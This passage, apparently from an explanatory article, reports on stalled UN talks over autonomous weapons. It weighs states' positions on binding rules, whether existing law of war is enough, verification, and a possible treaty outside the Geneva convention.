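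Russia and the United States opposed binding rules, and Israel had signalled that it would too. РБК-Україна, citing *The Guardian*, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, and says China was willing to support a new protocol. But IBTimes UK, citing NPR, counts France and Germany among those that wanted a timetable for binding rules. France's September statement may explain the conflicting reports, because its delegate said the new mandate could be for negotiations but offered to accept something else if others disagreed.

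Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia deliberately stalled while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. Meyer was less willing to blame one country. According to an AFP report carried by Head Topics as *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, he said "Nobody's innocent" and suggested that other governments were sheltering behind Russia.

### The argument that existing law is enough

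The United States argues that the law of war already provides a framework for these weapons, and Russia, India and Turkey agree (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). That law forbids attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive. It applies to every weapon, even after its software changes. A treaty written around today's technology might be out of date before enough governments had ratified it.

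Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that people must control them but wanted each state to decide how. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that countries face different threats.

The US delegate also proposed that the experts work out in detail how existing rules apply, with subgroups for legal and technical problems, and that governments voluntarily explain how they carry out their obligations. If armies disclosed how they test detectors and set operating limits, commanders elsewhere might learn more than they would from a vague treaty.

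Opponents of a ban also argue that if nobody can check compliance, a government that obeys may find itself fighting one that doesn't. Drones that still work under jamming give an army an advantage, so Ukraine, for example, would take a serious risk by giving them up because Russia promised to do the same.

But governments have accepted unverified limits before. In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, without setting up inspections, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined. Few armies badly wanted such lasers, so the ban was easy to accept. Autonomous target selection is far more useful, so a ban on all of it would be much harder to agree on than a ban on using it against people.

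Existing law also leaves important questions open. It forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires precautions, but it doesn't specify what error rate is acceptable for a detector, how long a weapon may search after losing contact, or whether its owner must record who chose the target. Each army can answer these questions for itself, as Russia prefers, and an army under pressure will be tempted to choose answers that let it keep attacking.

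The law of war is least helpful in preventing unintended escalation because it mainly regulates how armed forces fight once a conflict has begun. A drone boat that fires on a rival's warship in peacetime could obey every rule about civilians and still start a war. An agreement on incidents would help prevent this even if Washington and Moscow are right that no new law on targeting is needed.

### A treaty without the major powers

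Supporters of a treaty could take it to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a vote. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the Geneva convention. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November that states can conclude such treaties within 15 months. By contrast, states last added a new protocol to the convention in 2003.

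A treaty binds only the countries that join it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, but the ban still reduced the use and trade of mines and made them less acceptable. Five NATO members that border Russia left it around the beginning of 2026 because they wanted mines for their own defence. They had destroyed their stocks and needed to buy or make new mines, whereas a country that left a treaty on autonomous weapons might need only a software update to restore the capability.

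South Africa wanted negotiations on binding rules but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. India and South Korea shared its concern about competing sets of rules. Panama's delegate, by contrast, proposed that the experts meet for no more than five days a year if they were only going to repeat the discussions of the last ten years.

The experts will also have to return to the review of modified weapons, which matters most for add-ons. In September, France and the United States both listed it among the subjects the group had not agreed on. Governments could agree on when an update requires a new legal review before they decide whether the whole instrument is binding. Such a rule would give military lawyers a reason to examine a new module before a workshop fits it, though it wouldn't let one country inspect another's drones.
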